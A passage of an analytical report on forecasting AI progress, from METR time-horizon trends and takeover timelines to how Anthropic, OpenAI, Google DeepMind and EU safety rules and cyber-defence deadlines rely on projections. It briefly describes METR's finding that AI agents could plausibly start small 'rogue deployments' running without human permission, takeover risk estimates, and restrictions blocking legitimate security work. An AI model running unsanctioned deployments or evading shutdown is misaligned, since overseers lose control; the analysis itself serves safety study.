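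Agreement between measures can help confirm a trend, but only if the measures don't share the same errors. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page takes its figures directly from METR, so it provides no separate check. METR's own estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were so far apart that it relied on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol wasn't far beyond existing models. That was a reasonable way to judge the model's danger, but because the conclusion relied partly on the trend, it can't count as new evidence that the trend continued.

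AISI, Lyptus Research and OpenAI provide better checks because they ran their own tests. OpenAI's doubling time in the table comes from the earlier calculation, based on the rise in its 50% horizon on internal research tasks from 51 to 133 minutes in seven months.

| Measure | Success rate | Doubling time (months) | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software, January 2026 suite, since 2024 | 50% | 2.9 | 4.2-fold |
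| METR, software, November 2026 suite | 50% | 3.6 | 3.2-fold |
| AISI, hacking, February 2026 estimate | 80% | 4.7 | 2.4-fold |
| OpenAI, internal research tasks | 50% | 5.1 | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research, hacking, since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 | 2.1-fold |

These tests cover different skills and periods, yet all of them imply that horizons at least double in six months. The highest growth factor is twice the lowest, so the tests are much better evidence of rapid growth than of an exact rate. METR's two rows count as one source.

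Even the separate tests share some causes of error. They measure models from many of the same companies, and most of their tasks have answers that a computer can check. According to METR's note on the limits of its method, developers train models extensively on such tasks, which makes it hard to build a test that doesn't overstate performance in ordinary work. If that training helps less with ordinary work than with the tests, all the tests could show the same rapid growth while practical ability grows more slowly.

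Testing models on ordinary work is therefore the most valuable check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its capability index. This shows a gap between benchmark scores and practical ability at one date, but not whether the gap is growing.

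*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that it is growing, because the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The 50% horizon in the table rose at a rate closer to the benchmark's. So on OpenAI's research work, the trend has predicted fairly well the length of tasks that models complete about half the time, but has overestimated the length of tasks they complete reliably.

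## Should a projection assume that progress is speeding up?

For the next six months, the best central assumption is that progress continues at its recent rate, and a reasonable upper case is that it keeps speeding up. The choice hardly changes a six-month projection, but it can shift the date when a forecaster expects AI to take over AI research by a year or more. In November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their dates much earlier after METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Critics replied that one fast year doesn't show that the pace will keep rising.

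### Three assumptions on one index

Imagine a capability index that stands at 100 today. It gained one point a month for years, and now gains two. A forecaster can assume that it will return to one point a month, that it will stay at two, or that the pace will double again over the next year. Under the last assumption, the pace after t months is 2 × 2^(t/12) points a month, and the total gain is:

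gain = 2 × (12 / ln 2) × (2^(t/12) − 1)

The last two columns of the table convert the gains into growth of the time horizon, assuming that every seven points double it.

| Assumption | Index after 6 months | Index after 18 months | Horizon growth in 6 months | Horizon growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run rate | 106 | 118 | 1.8-fold | 6-fold |
| Recent rate | 112 | 136 | 3.3-fold | 35-fold |
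| Rising rate | 114 | 163 | 4.1-fold | 530-fold |

After six months, a projection that assumes a rising rate is two points ahead of one that assumes the recent rate, or about five weeks of progress at today's pace. Current tests could not distinguish these projections, 114 and 112, because METR's interval for a single recent model covers about 11 months of progress. After 18 months the gap is 27 points, more than a year's progress. It widens quickly because the projection error from a wrong acceleration grows roughly with the square of time, while the error from a wrong rate grows in proportion to time.

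Over short periods, the choice between the long-run and the recent rate of progress matters more than whether a projection assumes acceleration. Epoch AI's backtest favoured the recent rate, though curves that bend upwards did nearly as well.

### What a rising rate requires

The usual reason to expect progress to speed up is a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. This happens only if AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset its growing difficulty. Suppose that each ten-point gain on the index lets researchers work 1.3 times as fast but makes the next improvement 1.25 times as hard to find. The pace then rises by only 4% for every ten points. If the next improvement becomes 1.4 times as hard to find, the pace falls even though AI is helping researchers more.

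Nobody has measured these two factors well. *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026) calls the speed of this process one of the biggest blank spots in its author's view of the future. AI companies may soon have far more AI researchers than their computing power can support, and no one has seen how research proceeds under those conditions. According to the essay, the loop could stall for lack of computing power or "go vertical".

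### AI Futures' November update

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) on 10 November, five days after METR's report. The forecasts focus on a milestone the group calls the Superhuman AI Researcher. An AI reaches this milestone when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on the AI than employ the world's best researchers without any AI.

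In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Eli Lifland's median was about 2030, according to thezvi. All the forecasters now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

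METR's report was the biggest reason. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI is making Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date in several ways. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

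| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can sustain the loop | During 2027 |
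| AI Futures' full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The straight-line method assumes no further acceleration and still gives a date in 2027. Much of the change in the group's forecasts therefore comes from accepting the recent rate of progress, and someone who doubts feedback loops would also have to dispute that rate to reject a date that early. Only the last method puts the milestone within six months of the update.

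That method is also the most fragile. The full model simulates many possible runs of history, and Lifland and colleagues discarded those that didn't match METR's estimate of the speed-up. Even in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than one run in 25 had reached a speed-up that large. In a typical run that they kept, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the forecast dates moved later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is almost exactly the pace of a quantity that doubles in a year, like the invented index.

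METR's estimate is much less precise than 1.7 suggests. If AI's share stays at 80%, the low end of METR's range, an overall acceleration of 1.3, would mean that AI was making Anthropic only about 1.2 times as fast. The speed-up in November would then be about the same as the 1.2 assumed for May, with no sign of a rising rate. Users of a model that gave 1.7 a very low probability should also give the lower values more weight. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned of possible errors and could not establish why their model had been wrong.

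### Christiano's lectures

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Paul Christiano as the best-known defender, at the time, of the view that AI would change the world gradually, though he gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, in which AI becomes vastly more capable in a short time. In 2023, Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* summarised his timelines as a 15% chance of powerful AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. According to thezvi, Christiano now says that the clearest mistake in his past predictions was expecting progress to be slower than it was.

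His main argument in the Hinton Lectures, which he gave from 9 to 11 November 2026, compares AI research with mathematics. He said that AI had produced more mathematical progress in October than people had in the previous decade. thezvi reports in *AI #189* that OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems that month, using about three hours of heavy computation on each. In late November, thezvi also credited Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge in *AI #196* with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the field.

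Christiano then asked what would follow if the same thing happened in machine learning. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that machine learning resembles mathematics and that companies invest far more money and attention in automating machine learning. But he accepted that it is "messier" than mathematics and more limited by a shortage of computing power.

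These differences matter for the next six months because a computer can check a formal proof without running any experiments, whereas an idea for training a better model may need a long and expensive test. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* presents mathematics as a preview of AI's progress in other fields, but notes that AI has moved much faster in mathematics than elsewhere. The October results are therefore good evidence that a field can change suddenly, but weaker evidence that AI research will do so next.

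Christiano's other evidence was a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that AI systems did less than 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and now do about 40%. This rise doesn't require acceleration. On an S-shaped curve, steady progress that takes a score from 2% to 40% in one year would have taken it from 0.06% to 2% the year before, a rise too small to notice. Extending the curve by six months gives 79%.

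Two months before the lectures, Christiano put the probability of sustained acceleration at 50%. By the lectures he had raised it to about two-thirds, though he said the data behind this deserved little confidence. Moving from even odds to two to one is a moderate change, and it is the right response to evidence that is twice as likely if the acceleration will last than if it won't.

Christiano's warnings about the near future sound more dramatic. In the first lecture he said there was meaningful risk of an AI takeover within six to 12 months, although much of the risk lay further ahead. In October, before METR's report, he had spoken of six to 18 months in an interview for BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. Infobae notes that in September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year. In November he told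 Patel that the figure was nearer 10% than 1%, which is vague enough to be consistent with his September estimate.

He also expects progress to slow eventually, but sees no evidence that this will happen in the next four years. That supports using the recent rate, but it doesn't show that the rate will rise.

### Could it be a one-time gain?

The main objection to assuming a rising rate is that new training methods can bring a burst of progress that ends once developers have used them fully. A forecaster who measures the rate during the burst will project too much. This objection predates METR's report, and the essay *METR Time Horizons* made it in early 2026 about reinforcement learning. On the invented index, if such a burst ended today, a projection from the recent rate would overestimate the next six months' gain by six points.

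The best evidence against a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview is that Anthropic's unreleased models continue along the steeper line, as thezvi notes. But the gains from a new training method can take several generations of models to exhaust, so a year of fast progress could still have a temporary cause. Toby Ord's lower estimate, which followed METR's report, is still 1.4 times the earlier rate, so even by his estimate, a projection that assumed the long-run rate would be too slow.

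Ord had raised a related concern about cost in essays from 2025. Reinforcement learning uses computing power inefficiently, because a model may write thousands of words and get feedback only on whether its final answer was right. Much of the gain also comes from letting the model work longer on each problem, which adds to the cost of every use. The hacking tests support his second point, since the best models' time horizon was about seven times as long with a token budget 20 times as large. METR's finding that training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration partly answers Ord's concern, but it provides little information about the cost of using the models.

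### Could more spending explain it?

Karthik Tadepalli, the economist whose check of public data had supported METR's result, soon became less comfortable with the conclusions others drew from it. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that computing power for experiments probably matters about as much as AI's help. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of the speed-up, but not faster growth in the computing power researchers use to test ideas. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it.

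Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt to calculate that doubling the growth of this experimental compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

Tadepalli also doubts the staff polls. His earlier analysis assumed that AI makes each researcher seven times as fast. Under his assumptions, a sevenfold speed-up is worth as much as having 49 times as many researchers, so Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its research staff to losing its best AI models. He suspects few people there would agree. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same reasoning,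 this implies that each researcher is only 1.3 times as fast, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

Multiplying that by the 1.24 from experimental compute gives slightly less than 1.4, which is inside METR's range but well below its central estimate. But the comparison with GPT-5.2 probably makes AI's contribution look too small. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and was already a capable coding assistant, so the survey measured the gain from about a year of newer models, whereas METR compared Anthropic's pace with a period that began in March 2024. Tadepalli expects the true contribution to be somewhat higher than the survey implies.

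Tadepalli's other main argument is based on Google DeepMind. If a company's internal AI were the chief cause of its progress, the companies with the strongest internal models should pull ahead of the rest. Instead, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon have closed much of the gap between Google's public models and those of OpenAI and Anthropic, although Google's own results on automating research look more modest than those METR describes at Anthropic. Tadepalli concedes that the gap between unreleased models may be larger. Google may also have gained from its own AI or from ideas that spread between companies.

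For a six-month projection, the cause of the acceleration matters less than whether the faster pace will last. Companies that have already bought chips can keep increasing their spending on experiments for six months, so the recent rate would also hold if that spending explains the acceleration. Projecting a rate that keeps rising is harder to justify, because spending would have to grow faster and faster.

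### Do the gains carry over to real work?

Ramez Naam's November article, which takes METR's report into account, gives a different reason for caution. AI can complete real research tasks with an 80% success rate only when they take up to about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that convert capability-index scores into METR's time horizons are 41 and 33 times as long. The time horizons on the original *AI 2027* curve are more than 100 times too long.

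Before METR's report, Greenblatt judged in Redwood Research's article on software tasks that time horizons were only two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tests, and that this gap was not growing quickly. The two estimates may be closer than they appear, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam accepts that a specialist in the exact field may be up to ten times faster. If company researchers judge task length by their own speed, adjusting for a tenfold difference would reduce the 33-fold gap to about 3.3-fold.

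Naam argues that this gap is widening, which matters because a constant gap wouldn't affect the growth rate. His figures are strong evidence against using METR's chart to predict what agents will do reliably on their own. They are weaker evidence about how fast a whole laboratory progresses, because AI contributes there mostly by helping researchers who check its work.

The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to fast projections long before METR's report. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* quotes him calling the *AI 2027* narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". He has also argued that a rising trend in what AI can do half the time is weak evidence that people can depend on it. Naam's figures support him on reliability. But an unreliable assistant can still speed up research when its mistakes are easy to find, so the objection doesn't rule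 out a faster pace.

Even full automation of AI research might not lead quickly to AI that outperforms people at everything. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only AI research, while people with longer timelines usually expect the delay to come after that research is automated, for example when developers need data from other fields.

### Why did forecasts move by years?

The AI Futures Project had revised its forecasts several times before November, sometimes to earlier dates and sometimes to later ones. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, partly because the group had become less optimistic about AI speeding up research. The Independent reports that Kokotajlo then gave his own forecast as "around 2030". By April, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*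 (2026), his median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the group said its dates had hardly changed and that it felt "somewhat more confident".

A forecaster who follows the evidence should sometimes move dates later and sometimes earlier. This record counts against Tadepalli's complaint that people's updates are "suspiciously asymmetric", at least for this group. A result that a model gave less than a 4% chance should change the forecasts based on that model.

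thezvi thinks that many people were correcting an earlier mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and Anthropic had published its own estimate six weeks before METR's report. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. thezvi himself made only small changes, and still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

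Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, quotes a reading of AI Futures' earlier figures in which AI's effect on research had reached only 17% of the level that *AI 2027* predicted for that date. After METR's report, AI Futures judged that the effect was ahead of the scenario. AI may have become much more useful in between, but such a large swing also suggests that the group could not measure the effect well at either date.

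The alarmed forecasters' changes were not fully independent. Both Christiano and AI Futures relied heavily on METR's report, and few people outside METR and Anthropic have seen the report's most important evidence. METR said much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the forecasters as a small world and notes that Cotra, another prominent voice, is married to Christiano.

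The assumption matters much more, though, for forecasting a distant date than for projecting six months ahead. A critique of AI Futures' model, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, found that changing one setting, for how quickly growth in time horizons speeds up, could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In the invented index, a milestone 50 points above today's level would be 50 months away at the long-run rate, 25 at the recent rate, and between 15 and 16 at the rising rate. Switching from the first assumption to the last would bring the date forward by almost three years, but would raise the six-month projection only from 106 to 114.

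## Which safety rules and cyber-defence deadlines rest on these projections?

AI companies use short-range projections in their safety rules mainly to judge whether a model could become dangerous before the next scheduled review. Cyber-defence deadlines depend instead on how soon attackers are expected to have models as good at hacking as today's best. Most of these uses need only a plausible early date, because adding safeguards too late is usually worse than adding them too early. An accurate date matters where acting early is expensive, for example when a power company has to shut down equipment to update it.

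### How large a safety margin has to be

Suppose a company wants stronger safeguards in place before any of its models reaches a time horizon of 40 hours. (The threshold is invented, since real frameworks describe dangerous abilities in words.) The company reviews its models every six months, and its best model has a horizon of 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. With a doubling time of D days, the number of days until a model reaches the threshold is:

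T = D × log₂(40 / 12) = 1.74 × D

If the company waits until the next review to start work, the safeguards will be ready after R + L days, where R is the review interval (182.6 days) and L is the time needed to build them. It therefore has to start now if T is less than R + L. The same reasoning gives an alarm level, the horizon at which a review should order the work:

alarm level = 40 / 2^((R + L) / D)

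The table applies both formulas to METR's three doubling times from January 2026.

| Doubling time (days) | Days until 40 hours | Alarm level if safeguards are ready at once | Alarm level if they take 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 | 154 | 9.6 hours | 6.0 hours |
| 130.8 | 227 | 15.2 hours | 11.1 hours |
| 196.5 | 341 | 21.0 hours | 17.0 hours |

If the safeguards are ready immediately, a six-monthly review is too slow only at the fastest rate, where the model crosses the threshold 29 days before the next review. If the safeguards take 60 days to build, the company has to start building them now even at the middle rate, because 12 hours is above the alarm level of 11.1 hours.

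Uncertainty about the model's current ability makes a larger difference. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the upper end, the model has already passed the threshold, while at the lower end it would need another 381 days at the middle rate.

A company can still decide sensibly without knowing which figure is right. Suppose being late would do 20 times as much harm as building the safeguards one review too early. The company should then start now if its chance of being late by waiting is more than 1 in 21, or about 5%. This is why METR used the top 2.5% of its projections as a ceiling when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If being early were as bad as being late, the company should start only when that chance was above 50%, and it would need a much better forecast.

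### How often Anthropic reviews its models

Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally set its safety margin in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The 2023 version required new tests after every fourfold increase. It also required a sixfold buffer, which meant the tests had to give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach a dangerous level. Effective compute could therefore grow fourfold between tests without a model crossing that threshold unnoticed.

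The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, and 81-fold when progress is twice as fast. At the normal pace, the old sixfold buffer lasts 9.8 months and the fourfold increase takes 7.6 months. At the doubled pace, they last 4.9 and 3.8 months. Tests tied to effective compute therefore become more frequent when progress speeds up, but tests on a fixed calendar don't. At the doubled pace, effective compute grows ninefold in six months, which is more than the old buffer allowed for.

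The buffer was hard to apply. In its account of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one area were not designed to establish a sixfold buffer and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. In October 2024 it replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further progress would affect the results. It also lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. The latest round had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques.

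A longer interval requires projecting further ahead but leaves more time to measure the starting level. Errors in the starting level are often the largest errors in a six-month projection, so the trade-off was reasonable when Anthropic made it. It is less reasonable if the pace of progress has doubled since then.

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Just before a new report appears, the information in the latest public one can be seven months old. At the growth rate METR has estimated since 2023, time horizons triple in that time. Anthropic's policy partly makes up for this delay by requiring an extra analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.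 This extra analysis depends on Anthropic noticing the change promptly rather than on a projected date.

Outside assessments also go out of date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it hard to detect and shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. METR could decide this without a precise forecast because it was confident enough in the trend to know that its conclusion would not hold for a year.

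### Has Anthropic reached "dramatic acceleration"?

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns the rate of progress itself. Anthropic considers its automated research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration". The second condition has several parts:

- Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI.
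- The pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring still faster progress.

Progress looks faster when it follows an unusually slow period, a problem METR raised about its own estimate. The second part guards against this.

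Anthropic has changed the definition of the threshold twice since February 2026. In April it clarified that the doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases where overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Anyone forecasting that Anthropic will cross the threshold by a certain date therefore has to say which version of the policy they mean.

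METR's acceleration figure of 1.97, described earlier, is very close to a doubling, but METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that the July models had not crossed the threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi, judged from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

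Anthropic used a projection to decide that it had met the threshold. On 2 November, the prospectus for its planned public share sale warned that it might "imminently" do so. In an amended version on 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, Zinner reports. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* also reports the change, citing Gizmodo. The day before the amendment, Anthropic published a safety report saying that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably did not meet the threshold. The two documents are compatible because the safety report is about one model, while the amended prospectus is about where the company's research is heading.

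The word "expect" in the policy allows this, for good reason. Benchmark scores lag behind capability gains, since the research behind a model is finished before anyone can test it. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. METR had already found this weakness in the company's February report. It criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully, and asked for evidence that would change earlier. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since.

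Nobody outside Anthropic can check this expectation. The company has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it removed its forecasts, along with other material, from METR's November assessment. A company about to sell shares also has a legal reason to disclose a possible risk early, so the timing of the announcement is weak evidence about when the acceleration happened.

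Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop training. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company's earlier policy was to stop unless it was sure that its AI would be safe, but Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. It now promises to delay development if it has a significant lead, or if all its closest competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't matched. Otherwise, the threshold calls for ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, and systematic tests of whether Claude has acquired dangerous goals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "no hard commitments".

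A plausible early date is enough to justify these measures, because they are useful even if the acceleration turns out to be smaller. A compulsory pause would need a more accurate estimate, since the company could lose months of work to a false alarm. External review falls between the two. The policy requires it when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over the threshold. Under that wording, a determination based only on future models doesn't yet trigger external review.

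At the end of November, Anthropic adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The wait starts whenever a new model is ready, so the rule works the same way whether the model comes earlier or later than projected.

### OpenAI's standing assumption

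OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of hacking capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The April 2025 version requires strong safeguards before OpenAI deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, so the company must prepare for that level before it knows how capable the finished model will be.

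In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it would plan and test as though each new model could reach High. Success on its capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. On 5 February 2026, less than two months after the announcement, OpenAI took the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High model, although it had no definite proof that the model had reached that level. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model.

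The standing assumption worked well for High. OpenAI did not have to predict which model would reach that level, and a forecast that put the event a year away would have left it unprepared. The drawback is that the restrictions sometimes block legitimate security work on models that don't need them. Planning for Critical was harder, because OpenAI had only about seven months between its first High model and its first Critical one. A company that began designing safeguards for Critical only after reaching High would have had time for one six-monthly review.

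### Google DeepMind's early warnings and the EU Code

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels for dangerous abilities. To leave a safety margin, it sets a lower test result as the alert threshold for each level. Once a model reaches that threshold, a later model might reach the critical level before the next tests. If progress is too fast for the existing margin, the 2025 version allows the company to test more often or lower the alert threshold.

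In April 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. It thought revisions in the following months might reach the critical level, and sped up its work on safeguards. Seven months later, it found that Gemini 3 Pro had still not reached that level. Being early doesn't make the warning a mistake, because an alarm designed to go off whenever a crossing is possible will often go off without one following. But if it went off for every model, staff would soon stop treating it as urgent.

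The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires forecasts more directly. Companies that sign its safety chapter divide each serious risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for improvements after the assessment and for tests that understate a model's abilities. Companies generally have to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models on the market at least every six months.

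These estimates don't have to be exact to be useful for preparing safeguards. The AI Office will also be able to compare them with what happens, but it would learn little from a company that always gives very wide ranges. Outsiders can't make the same comparison because companies don't have to publish the full documents.

### Rules without a projection

Frameworks differ on whether persuasion counts as a dangerous ability. The EU Code lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that every signatory must assess, and Google added a critical level for it in September 2025. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework five months earlier. Anthropic's current thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in sensitive positions, and automated research, but not persuasion. A projected gain of half a percentage point in six months would be little help in scheduling safeguards,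 so testing each new model for manipulation makes more sense.

CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* supports the call for a 30-day review of new frontier models before their release, made in the US executive order of 2 June 2026. This check also doesn't depend on projecting a trend, because reviewers can examine the finished model. However, a review before public release comes too late for dangers that arise while a company is using the model internally, which is the situation METR examined in its risk report.

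### The head start from restricting Mythos Preview

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking either, so the company's best-known cyber precaution was a separate decision. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it withheld the model from the public and gave access to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing. More than 40 other organisations also got access, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar model.

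If this head start lasts only a month before a rival releases a comparable model, participants have to concentrate on the most dangerous weaknesses, but with a year they can also deal with older and less accessible systems. A restricted release is therefore one of the few cases where the projected date has to be accurate to within a few months. However, a longer head start would do less for power grids, water treatment and factories, because Glasswing appeared to leave out the major makers of their control equipment, as IAPS points out.

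Governments might have begun preparing earlier if they had expected Mythos Preview. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US congressional hearing that they should have expected it, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 followed long-standing trends. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, an organisation supported by the large AI companies. His main numerical evidence is that Apollo Research forecast a score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified, which was fairly close to the scores of the leading models in early 2026 and to Mythos Preview's 93%.

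But that benchmark tests software repair, and the two studies that measured hacking directly, by the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Epoch AI, both put Mythos Preview ahead of the trend. Meserole also cites the growing number of unknown software weaknesses found by AI. Berkeley researchers found 15 in spring 2025, and Google reported about 20 that summer. IAPS reports more than 500 found by Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and thousands by Mythos Preview in April. These counts depend on how much software people searched and how much they spent, so they can't show whether the latest jump was on trend. They do support Meserole's more modest point that officials had at least a year of warning about the direction of progress.

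### How soon would others catch up?

Anthropic's Jack Clark said within a week of the announcement that Mythos was "not a special model". He predicted that other companies would soon have equally capable models and that open-source Chinese models would match it within a year and a half (Semafor, *Anthropic co-founder*, 2026). Other estimates were shorter. The table converts each estimate into a date by which other models would match Mythos Preview.

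| Source | Who catches up | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, April 2026 | Other companies | Soon |
| Clark, April 2026 | Open-source Chinese models | By October 2027 |
| IAPS, spring 2026 | Foreign adversaries | November 2026 or sooner |
| CSIS, mid-2026 | China | Already, or by about mid-2027 |
| AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months | Open-weight models | August to November 2026 |

IAPS got its date by adding seven months to the date of Mythos Preview, based on an estimate of how far Chinese AI trails American AI in general. The same method gave September 2026 for reaching the level of Opus 4.6. CSIS based its much wider range on a survey of other assessments.

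Clark's first prediction came true within weeks. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model was about level with the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated company network, but a few months behind it on Epoch AI's hacking index. Anthropic's lead over other American companies was therefore between a few weeks and a few months.

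Open-weight models took longer. In the joint British and American test in July, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps on that network, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, which had come out in February. That suggests a lag of about five months, which is within AISI's range and two months shorter than IAPS had assumed. The estimate is rough because each model had only ten attempts. Kimi K3 was also well short of Mythos Preview's 22 steps, so the test doesn't show whether the November date was right.

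These estimates have an advantage over projections of the frontier, because testers have already measured most of the predicted range of capabilities. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, in six months they will be somewhere between the frontier of a month ago and the frontier two months from now. Defenders can therefore expect attackers to be able to run something similar to today's best models, without safeguards, in about six months. At AISI's February growth rate, the three-month spread in the lag amounts to a factor of about 1.6 in the time horizon.

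The lag can change, though. Meserole warns about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, copying its abilities without its safeguards. Restricting access to the stronger model makes this harder, which could give defenders more time than the usual lag. IAPS recommends export controls on computing power partly for the same reason. Forecasts of when rivals will catch up therefore depend on government policy as well as on the trend.

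### Which patching advice depends on the date?

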